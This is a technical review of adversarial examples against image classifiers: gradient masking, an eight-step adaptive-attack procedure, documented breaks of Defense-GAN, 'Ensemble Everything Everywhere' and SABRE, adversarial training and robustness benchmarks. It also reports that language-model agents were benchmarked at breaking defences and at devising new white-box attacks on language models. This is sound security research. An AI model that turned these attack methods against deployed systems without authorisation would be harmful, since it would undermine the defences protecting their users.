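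The attack on Defense-GAN only partly succeeded. Defense-GAN searches for the image closest to the input that its generative network can produce, then classifies that image. With a change of variables, Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples among the images the network can produce. A perfect search would have returned these unchanged, but the real search altered them enough to undo the attack. A second attack used BPDA, which replaces the defence with a stand-in on the backward pass, and fooled the classifier on 45% of the images. Defense-GAN's resistance on the remaining 55% therefore depends more on flaws in the search than on the idea behind the defence. BPDA also broke PixelDefend, so in this study it was the method that worked in practice even where the obstacle was a long loop.

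The two defences that did not rely on obfuscated gradients both used adversarial training. The PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network kept 47% accuracy at the usual budget of 8/255. The other, a variant that mixes in adversarial examples made on an earlier network, kept 15% at about half that budget. Athalye and colleagues point out that Mądry and colleagues had run all five checks in their own evaluation. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training kept 30%, well below the PGD-trained network's 47%, because the encoding weakened the attack used in training and the network never learned to resist a strong one.

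### Passing the five tests does not clear a defence

Athalye and colleagues warned that their list might not cover every case of masking, but researchers began to treat the absence of all five signs as proof that a defence was sound. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) describes a counterexample, parametric noise injection, which adds random noise to a network's weights or internal values and learns how much to add. Its developers had reported that it passed the tests.

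Popovic and colleagues used a fast form of adversarial training to train networks with and without noise on images from 100 ImageNet classes. At a budget of 4/255, the network without noise had a robust accuracy of 50.9% under ten steps of PGD. Adding noise to the weights appeared to raise this to 60.6%. When the attack averaged 25 gradients at each step, the noisy network's robust accuracy fell to 44.5%, so the noise had made it less robust. The same reversal occurred for all 16 combinations of network, budget and noise type in the study.

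PGD still did better than FGSM against the noisy network, which had 71.2% accuracy under FGSM's single step. The noise weakened the gradient without making it useless, so the attacks kept their expected order but all found too few adversarial examples. Popovic and colleagues relied on the developers' paper for the claim that the defence passed the five tests, and did not repeat them on their own networks, but the reversal under averaging does not depend on those tests. They recommend adding EOT to the list of tests and acknowledge that the longer list may still miss some cases.

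Masking can also occur without rounding, randomness or loops. A literature review in *Auto-ART* (2026) describes imbalanced gradients, where one term of the loss has a much larger gradient than another and steers the attack in a poor direction. It reports that an attack that treats the terms separately did better than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defences. It also cites evidence that TRADES, a widely used form of adversarial training, masks gradients under some settings.

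Inspecting the gradients directly doesn't establish whether an attack has failed either. Durgule measured how closely the gradients at successive PGD steps agreed in direction and found similar patterns in adversarially trained networks with very different robust accuracies.

### An order of work for an adaptive attack

An adaptive attack is designed for the particular defence under test. Athalye and colleagues add that the evaluator must begin designing it only once the defence is final. If the developers change the defence in response to an attack, the evaluator has to start again with the new version.

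The 2019 guidelines by Carlini, Athalye and colleagues made this part of a checklist. In 2020 Tramèr, Carlini, Brendel and Mądry broke thirteen defences with adaptive attacks, which they described as the standard way to evaluate a defence. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, divide the technical core of the work into four tasks, modelled on the guidelines: run the defence, make it differentiable, try one gradient step, and then iterate. With the checks from the other sources, the whole procedure looks like this:

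1. Write down the claim: the images, the norm, the budget, what the attacker knows and the reported robust accuracy. Reproduce that accuracy with the original code. The threat model should not limit the attacker's computing time, because a defence that merely makes an attack ten times slower is no more robust.
2. Read the code and list every operation between the pixels and the label. Tramèr and colleagues argued that the code is a better guide than the paper's description. Mark the operations that are non-differentiable, random or part of a long loop.
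3. Write a function that takes an image and returns the class scores, and check it against the original defence on unaltered images.
4. Make the function differentiable, using a stand-in, averaging or a change of variables where necessary. Leave operations with useful gradients alone.
5. Take one FGSM step and compare it with random noise of the same size. If the step is no better than the noise, the gradient is useless, and the repair in operation 4 needs more work.
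6. Run PGD until more steps no longer help, and try restarts and other losses. Remove the components of the defence one at a time to find out which of them stops the attack.
7. Run at least one attack that uses only the scores and one that uses only the label. Check all the results for the five warning signs.
8. For each image, keep the most damaging result from any attack. Save the perturbed images, and let a separate program measure the perturbations and run the original defence on them.

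Running many attacks of the same type adds little, because five versions of PGD will all fail at the same rounding operation. Combining different attacks matters more, with an image counted as misclassified if any of them succeeds on it. If one attack succeeds on images 1 to 30 out of 100 and another on images 21 to 50, each alone leaves 70% accuracy, but the defence's accuracy under both is at most 50%.

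### "Ensemble Everything Everywhere"

In 2024 Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed the defence "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" and reported robust accuracies of 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100. The defence makes several copies of the image at different resolutions, adds noise and other random changes, and trains a separate classifier on each of several layers of the network. A rule called CrossMax combines the classifiers' scores. It subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores, then subtracts each class's highest remaining score from all of that class's scores, and returns the third-highest result for each class. The output depends on only a few layers at a time, and which layers it depends on can change abruptly as the image changes.

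When an attack on the defence had no budget, started from a blank image and aimed for "cat", it drew cat-like features, as attacks on robust networks often do. This also made the defence seem robust, but in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) used two existing diagnostic tests and found severe gradient masking.

The first step was to plot the loss over a plane through an image, with one axis pointing towards an adversarial example and the other in a random perpendicular direction. The surface was full of spikes. Holding the random choices fixed made it much smoother, and averaging over many random choices revealed a steadier slope that still had small spikes. The randomness was therefore one of the obstacles to the attack.

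The other diagnostic tests the attack instead of the defence. The evaluator replaces and retrains the network's last layer so that every image is guaranteed to have a nearby adversarial example. An adequate attack should find all of these examples. The attack from the original evaluation found only 60% of them.

Zhang and colleagues then trained the defence with the published code and strengthened PGD one change at a time. The accuracies are for 100 test images and a budget of 8/255:

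| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| + replace CrossMax with a plain average during the attack | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| + average gradients over the randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| + more steps, more averaging and a margin loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

Ordinary PGD run for hundreds of steps already did better than AutoAttack, probably because errors from the randomness partly cancel over that many steps. The largest single gain on CIFAR-10 came from removing CrossMax during the attack, then testing the resulting images on the full defence. Athalye and colleagues had found that leaving an operation out of both the forward and backward passes worked badly against two other defences, so an evaluator should try the attack both with and without the operation.

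Combining the best results of this attack and a similar one based on Auto-PGD left accuracy at 10.9% on CIFAR-10 and 13.6% on CIFAR-100. With 100 images, sampling error is about three percentage points, far too small to explain the gap between these results and the original claim. The 72% figure came from larger networks, longer training and additional adversarial training. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had not released those networks, so the corrected figures do not directly apply to those networks.

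The first version of the re-evaluation also had a serious error. Its attack ran in several stages, and each stage measured the budget from the previous stage's output instead of from the original image, so some perturbations were ten times the allowed size. Fort discovered the mistake. Zhang and colleagues then adopted the separate checking program in the last step of the procedure above, and the defence still failed by a wide margin.

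### SABRE

SABRE, by Diallo and Patras, filters an image before an adversarially trained network classifies it. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading security conference, accepted the paper for 2024. Diallo and Patras claimed that the best attacks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 succeeded only 11% of the time. Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, found signs of masking in their results. They reported about 93% accuracy at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.5, which is enough to turn every image grey. On recordings of spoken commands, accuracy rose from 83.6% without an attack to 91.2% under FGSM and 95.7% under 20 steps of PGD. Carlini had GPT-4, a language model, compare parts of the paper with the 2019 checklist, and it identified both problems.

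The cause was a misplaced repair. SABRE's filter was already differentiable, but the evaluation code had wrapped it in BPDA with the identity function as a stand-in, which replaced a useful gradient with a much worse one. Removing the wrapper took a change to one line. The developers then revised the code three times, and Carlini broke each new version:

| Version | Obstacle to the attack | Carlini's change | CIFAR-10 accuracy before | After |
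|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | unnecessary stand-in | remove it | about 89% | 0% |
| 2 | rounding with a reversed gradient | add a stand-in | – | 0% |
| 3 | rounding to eight levels | skip the rounding while attacking | 90% | 0% |
| 4 | unexplained | step in the opposite direction | 100% | 4% |

Version 2 is an extreme case of a wrong gradient. Its rounding function was supposed to be differentiable. Apart from a scale factor, the code computes

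$$\lfloor x \rfloor + (0 \text{ or } 1) - c\,x$$

for a small constant $c$. The first two terms are flat between jumps, so the derivative is $-c$, while the function as a whole rises with $x$. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so each step moved pixels the wrong way, however small $c$ was.

The evidence is weaker for versions 2 and 4 than for the other two. No trained CIFAR-10 network was available for version 2, so Carlini trained one with the published code. He does not know why reversing the steps works on version 4, and the developers did not confirm those adversarial examples. On MNIST, version 2 rounded every pixel to pure black or white, and the repaired attack succeeded on only 21% of the images. This rounding does protect digits that are already nearly black and white, and earlier work had reported an attack success rate of 13% against rounding alone.

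The developers replied that gradient-free attacks lay outside their threat model and that they had understood "adaptive" to mean choosing the best of several standard attacks for each image. Carlini answered that anyone who can compute gradients can also ignore them. The developers conceded that damaging perturbations exist in theory at a budget of 0.5 but said that an attack need not find them. Because any particular attack can miss such perturbations, the reported accuracy did not measure robustness.

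### Language-model agents as attackers

Repairing an attack takes expert time, so researchers have tested whether language models can do it. *AutoAdvExBench* tests agents, which are programs that let a language model read files and write and run code. The agent receives the code of a defence, a budget and 1,000 images to perturb. The benchmark contains 51 implementations of published image defences and 24 simplified versions from a self-study course. An agent breaks a defence if it reduces accuracy to less than half of what it was on the unaltered images.

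In the March 2025 version, the best agent on the published defences used Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It got 31 of the 51 defences to run as a function from image to scores, made 22 of them differentiable, produced a useful FGSM step for 13 and broke 11 with PGD. It failed on more defences at the first stage than at any later one. Old software was a particular obstacle, and no model broke any of the 16 defences written for the first version of TensorFlow. Once agents had a useful gradient, they rarely had difficulty with the attack itself. But when the gradient misled PGD, they never correctly identified the repair.

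Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report higher figures in the July 2025 conference version. Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the published defences and the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 13%, but the two were almost equal on the simplified versions, at 79% and 75%. A combination of agents broke 37% of the published defences and 87% of the simplified ones.

These percentages do not show how many of the defences are sound. An agent may fail because it can't run the code, and some defences may have no attack that meets the threshold. A success is not conclusive either, because the benchmark's builders may have used worse settings than the original developers. Some of the defences had published attacks that the models could have seen in training, but giving an agent the attack paper did not noticeably help it. The figures are more than a year old, and *Claudini* (2026) reports that agents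 have since devised new white-box attack algorithms against language models that outperform existing ones.

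## Training against the attack, and what it achieved

In the 2018 study by Athalye and colleagues, the two defences that did not rely on obfuscated gradients both used adversarial training, which trains the network on adversarial examples generated against its current weights. Training involves tens of thousands of weight updates, each of which needs fresh adversarial examples. This is practical only because PGD finds them in a few passes through the network.

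### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for weights $\theta$ that minimise the average loss on labelled images. Mądry and colleagues replaced that loss with the loss after the worst allowed perturbation:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Bigl[\,\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta;\, x+\delta,\, y)\Bigr].$$

The inner maximisation is the fixed-budget attack, and the outer minimisation is training. If the inner maximum for an image is below $\log 2$, no perturbation within the budget can change its label. PGD only approximates the inner maximum, so it cannot provide this guarantee.

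One update of the 2017 CIFAR-10 network went like this:

1. Take a batch of training images and add a random perturbation of at most 8/255 to each.
2. Hold the weights fixed and run seven PGD steps of size 2/255 on every image.
3. Compute the loss on the perturbed images with their original labels, and its gradient with respect to the weights.
4. Move the weights a small distance against that gradient, discard the perturbed images and take the next batch.

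The attack uses no restarts, because each image gets a new random start the next time it comes up in training.

An ordinary update takes one forward and one backward pass. Here the attack takes seven of each and the weight update takes one more of each, so training needs eight times as many passes. The arithmetic grows by less because the attack skips part of the backward pass. For each layer, that pass normally computes two matrix products, $g x^\top$ for the weights and $W^\top g$ for the layer's input, and the attack needs only the second. If the forward product counts as one unit, seven attack steps take 14 units and the weight update takes 3, which is 5.7 times the arithmetic of an ordinary update. Recent CIFAR-10 work mostly uses ten attack steps. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) puts the compute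 for such an update at nine times that of an ordinary one.

### Danskin's theorem

The weight update treats the perturbed images as fixed, although the worst perturbation depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, justifies this. Let $g(\theta,\delta)$ be the loss on one image and $\phi(\theta) = \max_\delta g(\theta,\delta)$ its worst case. If $g$ has a continuous gradient in $\theta$ and a single perturbation $\delta^*$ gives the highest loss, then

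$$\nabla \phi(\theta) = \nabla_\theta\, g(\theta, \delta^*).$$

A small change in the weights also moves $\delta^*$. But at a maximum, a small allowed movement of $\delta$ doesn't raise the loss to first order, so this indirect effect is zero to first order.

One can check the theorem on a linear classifier with labels $y = \pm 1$, ignoring the limits of the pixel range. The worst $\ell_\infty$ perturbation is $\delta_i = -\varepsilon y\,\mathrm{sign}(w_i)$, and it reduces $y(w \cdot x + b)$ to

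$$y(w \cdot x + b) - \varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|.$$

The derivative of this expression with respect to $w_i$ is $y x_i - \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w_i)$, which equals $y(x_i + \delta_i)$. Treating the perturbed image as an ordinary training image gives the same derivative.

Training a neural network with PGD violates the conditions in two ways. ReLUs make the gradient jump at their kinks, and PGD finds local maxima, which may not be the highest points of the loss. Mądry and colleagues expect no trouble from the kinks, because training almost never lands exactly on one. For the local maxima, they note that the theorem still applies to a smaller set of perturbations in which PGD's result has the highest loss. The update then lowers the worst loss within that set but may raise the loss elsewhere.

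Suppose the weights depend on a single number $\theta$, and two perturbations A and B give losses of $1+\theta$ and $1-\theta$. At $\theta = 0$ they are equally bad. If the attack returns A, the update lowers $\theta$, for example to $-0.1$. The loss on A falls to 0.9, but the loss on B rises to 1.1, so the worst case is now worse. (The paper's corollary that the update helps at any maximum is therefore false as stated, because it requires the maximum to be unique.) If the next attack finds B, the next update moves $\theta$ back towards 0, its best value, and little harm is done. But if the attack never finds B, each update lowers $\theta$ further, and the training loss keeps improving while the network becomes more vulnerable.

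Training against PGD steadily reduced the adversarial loss on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. This alone could not rule out adversarial examples that PGD had failed to find, but the trained CIFAR-10 network kept 44.0% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 50.0% under seven-step PGD, so PGD had not missed many.

### Why training on one-step attacks fails

Training with FGSM would take twice as many passes as ordinary training, instead of eight times as many, but FGSM can keep missing B. In the two-pixel example, it moved to a corner where the margin was still 0.06, although the classifier mislabelled the image at another corner. If training used FGSM examples, that image would count as safe.

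A network can lower its FGSM loss by becoming robust or by learning to mask its gradient. Mądry and colleagues found gradient masking at 8/255. Their narrower CIFAR-10 network, trained on FGSM examples, correctly labelled 87.4% of unaltered images, 90.9% of FGSM images and none of the PGD images. Higher accuracy on FGSM images than on unaltered ones is characteristic of label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute the perturbation and produces a very restricted set of patterns, so the network can learn to infer the label from them.

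The wider FGSM-trained network was 95.1% accurate on FGSM examples made from its own gradients, but only 53.7% accurate on those transferred from an ordinarily trained network of the same architecture. A black-box attack that succeeds more often than the white-box one is one of the five signs of gradient masking. The problem is less severe at small perturbation budgets, because the loss is often linear enough for FGSM and PGD to find similar perturbations.

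The failure often arrives suddenly. You and Lee (2025), in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, describe catastrophic overfitting, in which robustness to PGD drops dramatically partway through one-step training. The training loss gives no warning, so anyone who trains this way should run PGD on some held-out images at regular intervals. You and Lee also survey the fixes:

- "Free" adversarial training takes the gradients for the pixels and the weights from the same backward pass, and so imitates several PGD steps at little extra cost.
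- FGSM-RS starts the single step from a random point in the allowed set, so the network sees more varied perturbations. N-FGSM uses stronger noise and omits the clipping.
- Gradient alignment adds a term to the training loss that rewards a high cosine similarity between the input gradients at $x$ and at a randomly perturbed $x+\eta$. This directly encourages the local linearity on which a single step depends.
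- Other methods vary the step size or start from the perturbation that the same image received in the previous epoch (one pass through the training set).

These fixes made fast training competitive with the 2017 method. In Croce and colleagues' RobustBench model list, a small network trained with random starts has 43.2% robust accuracy at 8/255 under AutoAttack, and one trained with gradient alignment has 43.9%. The PGD-trained network of 2017 has 44.0%, though its architecture differs.

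You and Lee's own proposal leaves the attack alone and changes the loss. Cross-entropy is a convex function of the class scores and its curvature is at most ½, so, with $\Delta = Z(x+\delta) - Z(x)$ as the change in the scores,

$$L(x+\delta) \;\le\; L(x) + \Delta^\top \nabla_Z L(x) + \tfrac14 \|\Delta\|_2^2 .$$

Training minimises the right-hand side. The last term penalises any large change in the scores, even one that leaves the loss at the attacked point low. You and Lee report that this made several existing fast methods more robust.

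The fixes can still fail at large budgets. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compares training methods on CIFAR-100 at four budgets. At the smallest, N-FGSM reached 22.7% accuracy under AutoAttack, close to the 23.8% of ten-step PGD training. At the largest, N-FGSM fell to 0.0%, while PGD training reached 4.1% and N-FGSM with an added regularisation term reached 3.5%.

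### Network capacity

A robust network has to give the same label throughout a box around each image. Mądry and colleagues argued that separating boxes takes a more complicated boundary than separating points, and therefore a larger network. They tested this on MNIST by repeatedly doubling the size of a small network that began with layers of 2 and 4 filters. The smallest versions reached good accuracy with ordinary training, but when trained on PGD examples they returned the same class for every image. As the networks grew, the loss on PGD examples fell.

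On CIFAR-10, making the layers ten times wider mainly helped PGD-trained networks recover accuracy on unaltered images, which rose from 79.4% to 87.3%. Accuracy under 20 steps of PGD rose only from 43.7% to 45.8%.

The robust MNIST network was small enough to inspect. Its first layer used only 3 of its 32 filters, and each of those had a single nonzero weight, so the layer computed $\max(0, \alpha x - \beta)$ for each pixel. If the threshold $\beta/\alpha$ is 0.5, brightening a black pixel to 0.3 does not change the filter's output. Adding such filters by hand did not work, since PGD fooled the resulting networks on every test image. The filters also have a zero derivative for dark pixels, which probably helps explain why the gradient-free Square Attack did better than Auto-PGD on this network. Thresholding helps much less with colour photographs because they have many intermediate pixel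 values.

### Robust accuracy from 2017 to 2026

Even PGD training can make a network less robust late in a run. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification*, call adversarial training the most effective defence, but observe that robust accuracy on test images fluctuates early in training and later declines while training accuracy keeps rising. This decline is called robust overfitting. In *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), a CIFAR-10 network trained on ten-step PGD examples reached its best robust test accuracy just after the first cut in the learning rate, at epoch 100, and then got worse. Stopping training early limits the overfitting, and Liu and colleagues blend each epoch's weights with earlier ones to reduce it. Overfitting also suggests that adversarial training needs more images than the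 50,000 in the CIFAR-10 training set, and adding images brought large gains.

The table shows selected networks from RobustBench's list, plus the 2017 network. Robust accuracy is accuracy under AutoAttack, with a perturbation limit of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet.

| Images | Year | Main change | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2017 | PGD training | 87.3% | 44.0% |
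| CIFAR-10 | 2019 | TRADES loss | 84.9% | 53.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2019 | additional unlabelled images | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2020 | larger network, additional images | 91.1% | 65.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2023 | better generated images | 93.3% | 70.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2024 | more generated images, larger network | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| ImageNet | 2019 | PGD training of a ResNet-50 | 62.6% | 29.2% |
| ImageNet | 2020 | wider ResNet | 68.5% | 38.1% |
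| ImageNet | 2022 | XCiT, a vision transformer | 73.8% | 47.6% |
| ImageNet | 2023 | Swin-L, a large transformer | 78.6% | 59.7% |

TRADES trains on the loss for the unaltered image plus a penalty for the largest change the attack can make to the network's output probabilities. A constant sets the weight of the penalty and therefore the balance between ordinary and robust accuracy.

The 2024 network was still first on RobustBench for CIFAR-10 in May 2026, and the ImageNet record has not changed either. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) counted 98 RobustBench entries for this budget, none later than 2024. RobustBench depends on submissions, so the lack of new records may partly reflect declining interest. Bunzel gives 75.28% for a variant called MeanSparse, which would put it first, but RobustBench lists it at 73.10%. RobustBench aims to list the lowest accuracy that any attack has achieved,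 so the lower figure is safer.

The list also excludes defences that use randomness, lack useful gradients or run an optimisation loop. It is mainly a record of adversarial training.

### What drove the gains

The effect of data is clearest for WideResNet-70-16, which appears several times in the CIFAR-10 list. It reached 57.1% in 2020 without additional images and 65.9% with them. A version that used generated images reached 66.1% in 2021, and one that used a better image generator reached 70.7% in 2023. The training recipes also changed between the later versions, so data may not account for the whole gain.

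Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, trained 320 CIFAR-10 networks with different losses, sizes, numbers of attack steps and training data, then fitted a model to predict robust accuracy from these choices. The most useful predictors were generated images, the loss and the number of weights. The choice of loss and averaging the weights over training mattered a great deal when the training data had no generated images. Adding generated images made both less important and network size more important.

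Bartoldson and colleagues found that earlier leaders had used compute inefficiently, training networks that were too large on datasets that were too small. With the same training compute as the 2023 leader, a network with 79 million weights instead of 267 million reached 71.6%. A network trained only on generated images reached 71.7%, so real photographs were not essential once the generator was good enough, though the generator itself had learned from real ones. The record of 73.7% took 500 million training samples and more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations.

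### What closing the gap would cost

Debenedetti and colleagues fitted a power law to their best networks at each level of compute:

$$\text{robust accuracy} \propto (\text{compute})^{0.01}.$$

Ten times as much compute multiplies accuracy by $10^{0.01} \approx 1.023$, which would raise 71% to about 72.7%. Going from 71% to 90% would take about 20 billion times as much compute. This estimate is very uncertain because the published exponent has only one significant digit. An exponent of 0.015 gives about 7 million, and 0.005 gives more than $10^{20}$. The experiments also used at most one million generated images, so they provide little evidence of what larger datasets could add.

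Bartoldson and colleagues varied the data much more, with training sets of up to 100 million images from generators of different quality. One of their scaling laws for the loss is

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E,$$

where $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of training images. The constants $B$ and $E$ depend on the quality of the images. More weights and images shrink the first two terms, but $E$ remains. Even with perfect generated images, the law predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%. Getting there would take about $10^{30}$ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest graphics processors of 2024. This is about a billion times the compute of the record network, so the estimate extrapolates far beyond the data. It assumes existing methods and would not apply to a substantially better training algorithm.

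Part of the remaining error comes from the benchmark. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 labelled the 2,629 adversarial images that the record network got wrong. They judged 727 of them invalid because the perturbation had made the original object unrecognisable or had created a convincing picture of another class. If people labelled all the other test images correctly, their accuracy on the full set would average 90.5%, close to the predicted ceiling. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.7% to 79.5%. The exact count is uncertain because the panel was small and the researchers on it knew the purpose of the test. Still, the benchmark's assumption that a budget of 8/255 preserves the true label does not always hold, at least when the attack targets a robust network.

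### What robust networks give up

Papers on robust networks usually report accuracy on unaltered images without saying what ordinary training would have achieved. Bunzel added that comparison for 186 RobustBench networks:

| Images and budget | Average accuracy on unaltered images | Average loss against an ordinary network of the same or similar architecture |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 87.5% | 7.6 points |
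| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$, 0.5 | 91.8% | 3.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 66.6% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$, 4/255 | 73.1% | 8.5 points |

About half the comparisons use a related architecture because no figure existed for the exact one. With exact matches only, the CIFAR-100 loss falls to 14.0 points and the others change by at most about half a point. The averages include old networks, and the best networks lose less. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 networks under $\ell_\infty$ average 93.7% accuracy on unaltered images, which is 5.9 points below the best ordinary classifier of any architecture. On RobustBench, MixedNUTS, which combines a robust network with an ordinary one, has 95.2% accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images and 69.7% under attack.

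Robustness is also largely specific to the norm and budget used in training. Doubling the budget cut the robust accuracy of one of Durgule's networks from 73% to 8%, and the CIFAR-10 defence that Scionis and colleagues ranked first under $\ell_\infty$ came 16th under $\ell_2$. Adversarially trained networks can also do worse than ordinary ones on image changes that no attacker chose. Croce and colleagues tested four networks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with heavy artificial fog. The ordinary network labelled 74.4% correctly, while the three trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks labelled between 22.0% and 38.8% correctly. Fog is an unfavourable case, since adversarial training helps on average across all the types of corruption in the collection these images came from.

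The robust accuracies in the RobustBench table are upper bounds obtained from attacks, not proven minimums. Certified accuracy at 8/255 is far lower.

In 2017 Mądry and colleagues wrote that their findings suggested secure neural networks were "within reach", but called their CIFAR-10 result "still far from satisfactory". They were right that larger networks would help, and the leading entries still build on their training method. But nine years later, an attacker who may change each colour value by 3% of its range can make the best listed CIFAR-10 network mislabel more than a quarter of the test images. On ImageNet, an attacker with half that budget can cause about 40% to be mislabelled. The claim held up best on MNIST, where the 2017 network has 88.5% robust accuracy under AutoAttack when each pixel may change by 30% of its range.

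## How easy gradient attacks fixed the attacker that the field studied

A robust accuracy at 8/255 describes resistance to one kind of attacker. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, surveyed papers on defences against small perturbations and found well over fifty with nearly the same rules. The attacker receives a random image from the data, may add any perturbation with a norm of at most $\varepsilon$, and tries to cause a wrong label. Many of these papers simulated the attacker with a gradient method, so one might suspect that researchers chose the attacker to suit the method. The suspicion fits some of the standard assumptions better than others:

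| Assumption | Reason from security | Reason from convenience |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker knows the model and the defence | a defence should not depend on secrecy | backpropagation needs the weights |
| The attacker changes only the input | tampering with the model calls for other defences | the weights stay fixed during the search |
| The change has a small norm around a given image | weak, since few real attackers face this limit | the projection is a simple formula |
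| The true label stays the same | none | a program can score the attack without a human judge |
| The score is an average over a test set | weak, since attackers can often choose their image | it works like ordinary test accuracy |

### Knowledge of the model

The white-box assumption is much older than gradient attacks. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* bases it on Kerckhoffs' principle, published in 1883, under which the designer of a security system should assume that the attacker knows how the system works. The defender may keep a small secret, such as an encryption key, if it is easy to replace after a leak and nobody can extract it by querying the system.

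A network's weights meet neither condition well. Replacing them requires retraining, and many adversarial examples would still work on the new network. An attacker with query access can also train a substitute network. Random choices that the defence makes afresh for each image do qualify as a secret, so Athalye and colleagues let the attacker know the distribution of these choices but not the choices themselves.

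White-box access is also convenient because PGD cannot run without it. But the security principle would have required researchers to assume white-box access even if gradients had been useless.

The rule that the attacker may change only the input serves mainly to distinguish this problem from others. Without it, an attacker could flip bits in the stored weights or plant a backdoor during training. Rando and colleagues note that an attacker who could retrain an image classifier would simply train it to be inaccurate.

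### Why a small norm

Early researchers had different reasons for studying small changes. Biggio and colleagues came from computer security and wanted to limit how far an attacker could alter a malicious file. Szegedy and colleagues wanted to understand what networks had learned. According to Gilmer's paper, which Goodfellow co-wrote, Goodfellow and colleagues intended norm-bounded adversarial examples as a toy problem, easy to score, and hoped that its solution would carry over to other problems.

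Scoring is easy because every image within distance $\varepsilon$ of a labelled test image is assumed to have the same true label. People have labelled the test images but not the perturbed versions that an attack produces. With this assumption, a program can mark the classifier's answer on any perturbed version within that distance. Gilmer and colleagues call this label propagation and point out that automatic evaluation is difficult for the rest of pixel space.

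Mądry and colleagues wrote that the allowed set should capture perceptual similarity between images. They used the $\ell_\infty$ ball, the set of all images whose pixel values each differ from the original's by at most $\varepsilon$, because earlier work had treated it as a natural choice. They left more comprehensive notions of similarity to future research.

The ball also suits PGD, which needs a formula for the projection after each step, such as clipping for $\ell_\infty$. Nobody has a function that reliably tests whether an image belongs to the set of "all images that a person would take to be the same picture", let alone one that finds the closest member.

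Easy projection only partly explains the choice of a small norm ball. A set that lets the attacker repaint every background pixel is just as easy to project onto, but someone has to mark the background of each image first. The small norm ball allows both gradient search and automatic scoring with no extra work per image.

Norm budgets were in use by 2013, four years before Mądry and colleagues made PGD the standard attack. Easy gradient attacks plausibly kept the norm ball in use long after its early users had called it a toy problem or a first step. The evidence is circumstantial, but the convention spread to problems it does not fit. A malware author needs a modified program to work but doesn't need it to resemble an earlier version. Yet Gilmer and colleagues found at least two papers that defended malware detectors against attackers who could change only a few of the features the detectors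 measured.

### The comparison with cryptography

Gradient methods shaped the attacker most directly through the idea of a first-order adversary, who uses only gradients of the loss. Mądry and colleagues compared this attacker with the polynomially bounded adversary of cryptography, whose computing time grows at most polynomially with the length of the key. Most modern ciphers are not secure against unlimited computation, so their designers aim for security against every polynomially bounded attacker.

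Mądry and colleagues limited the attacker's information rather than its computing time. They argued that researchers did not yet understand the computational complexity of many machine-learning problems well enough to set a time limit, and that nearly all optimisation in the field used first-order methods anyway.

The analogy is weaker than it seems, because the cryptographic definition covers every algorithm that meets the time limit, including those not yet invented, while the first-order definition covers only one family. An attacker can easily use an algorithm outside that family, such as Square Attack, which ignores the gradient and sometimes works better than gradient attacks. Evaluators have since stopped limiting the attacker to gradients, but most still require perturbations to stay within a norm ball.

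### The case for the norm ball

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* concedes that norm-bounded attacks are a "highly limited" threat model that does not match real threats perfectly. It defends the model by arguing that a network that fails this test will almost certainly fail more realistic ones. Rando and colleagues likewise call robustness in the norm ball a necessary but not sufficient condition.

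If an attacker limited to a small set of changes can fool a network, so can an attacker whose options include that whole set. Someone who uploads a picture and may alter it in any way that preserves its content can also make imperceptible changes, so a network that fails inside the norm ball fails against this attacker. The argument works only if the realistic attacker can make every change in the ball. A person who puts a sticker on a road sign cannot adjust every pixel by 8/255, so a failure inside the ball does not prove that the sticker will work.

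A fixed norm and budget also make claims about robustness testable. If a developer claims a certain accuracy at a certain budget, anyone can refute the claim by producing images within that budget that push accuracy below the claimed level. Athalye and colleagues tested each defence at the budget its own developers had chosen, so the developers could not object that the attack made larger changes than the defence was meant to handle. By 2018 three such studies had overturned the claims of 18 defences, according to Gilmer and colleagues. Rando and colleagues say the norm ball made it possible to compare methods quantitatively. The RobustBench ranking, certified bounds and adversarial training all depend on a precisely defined set of allowed changes.

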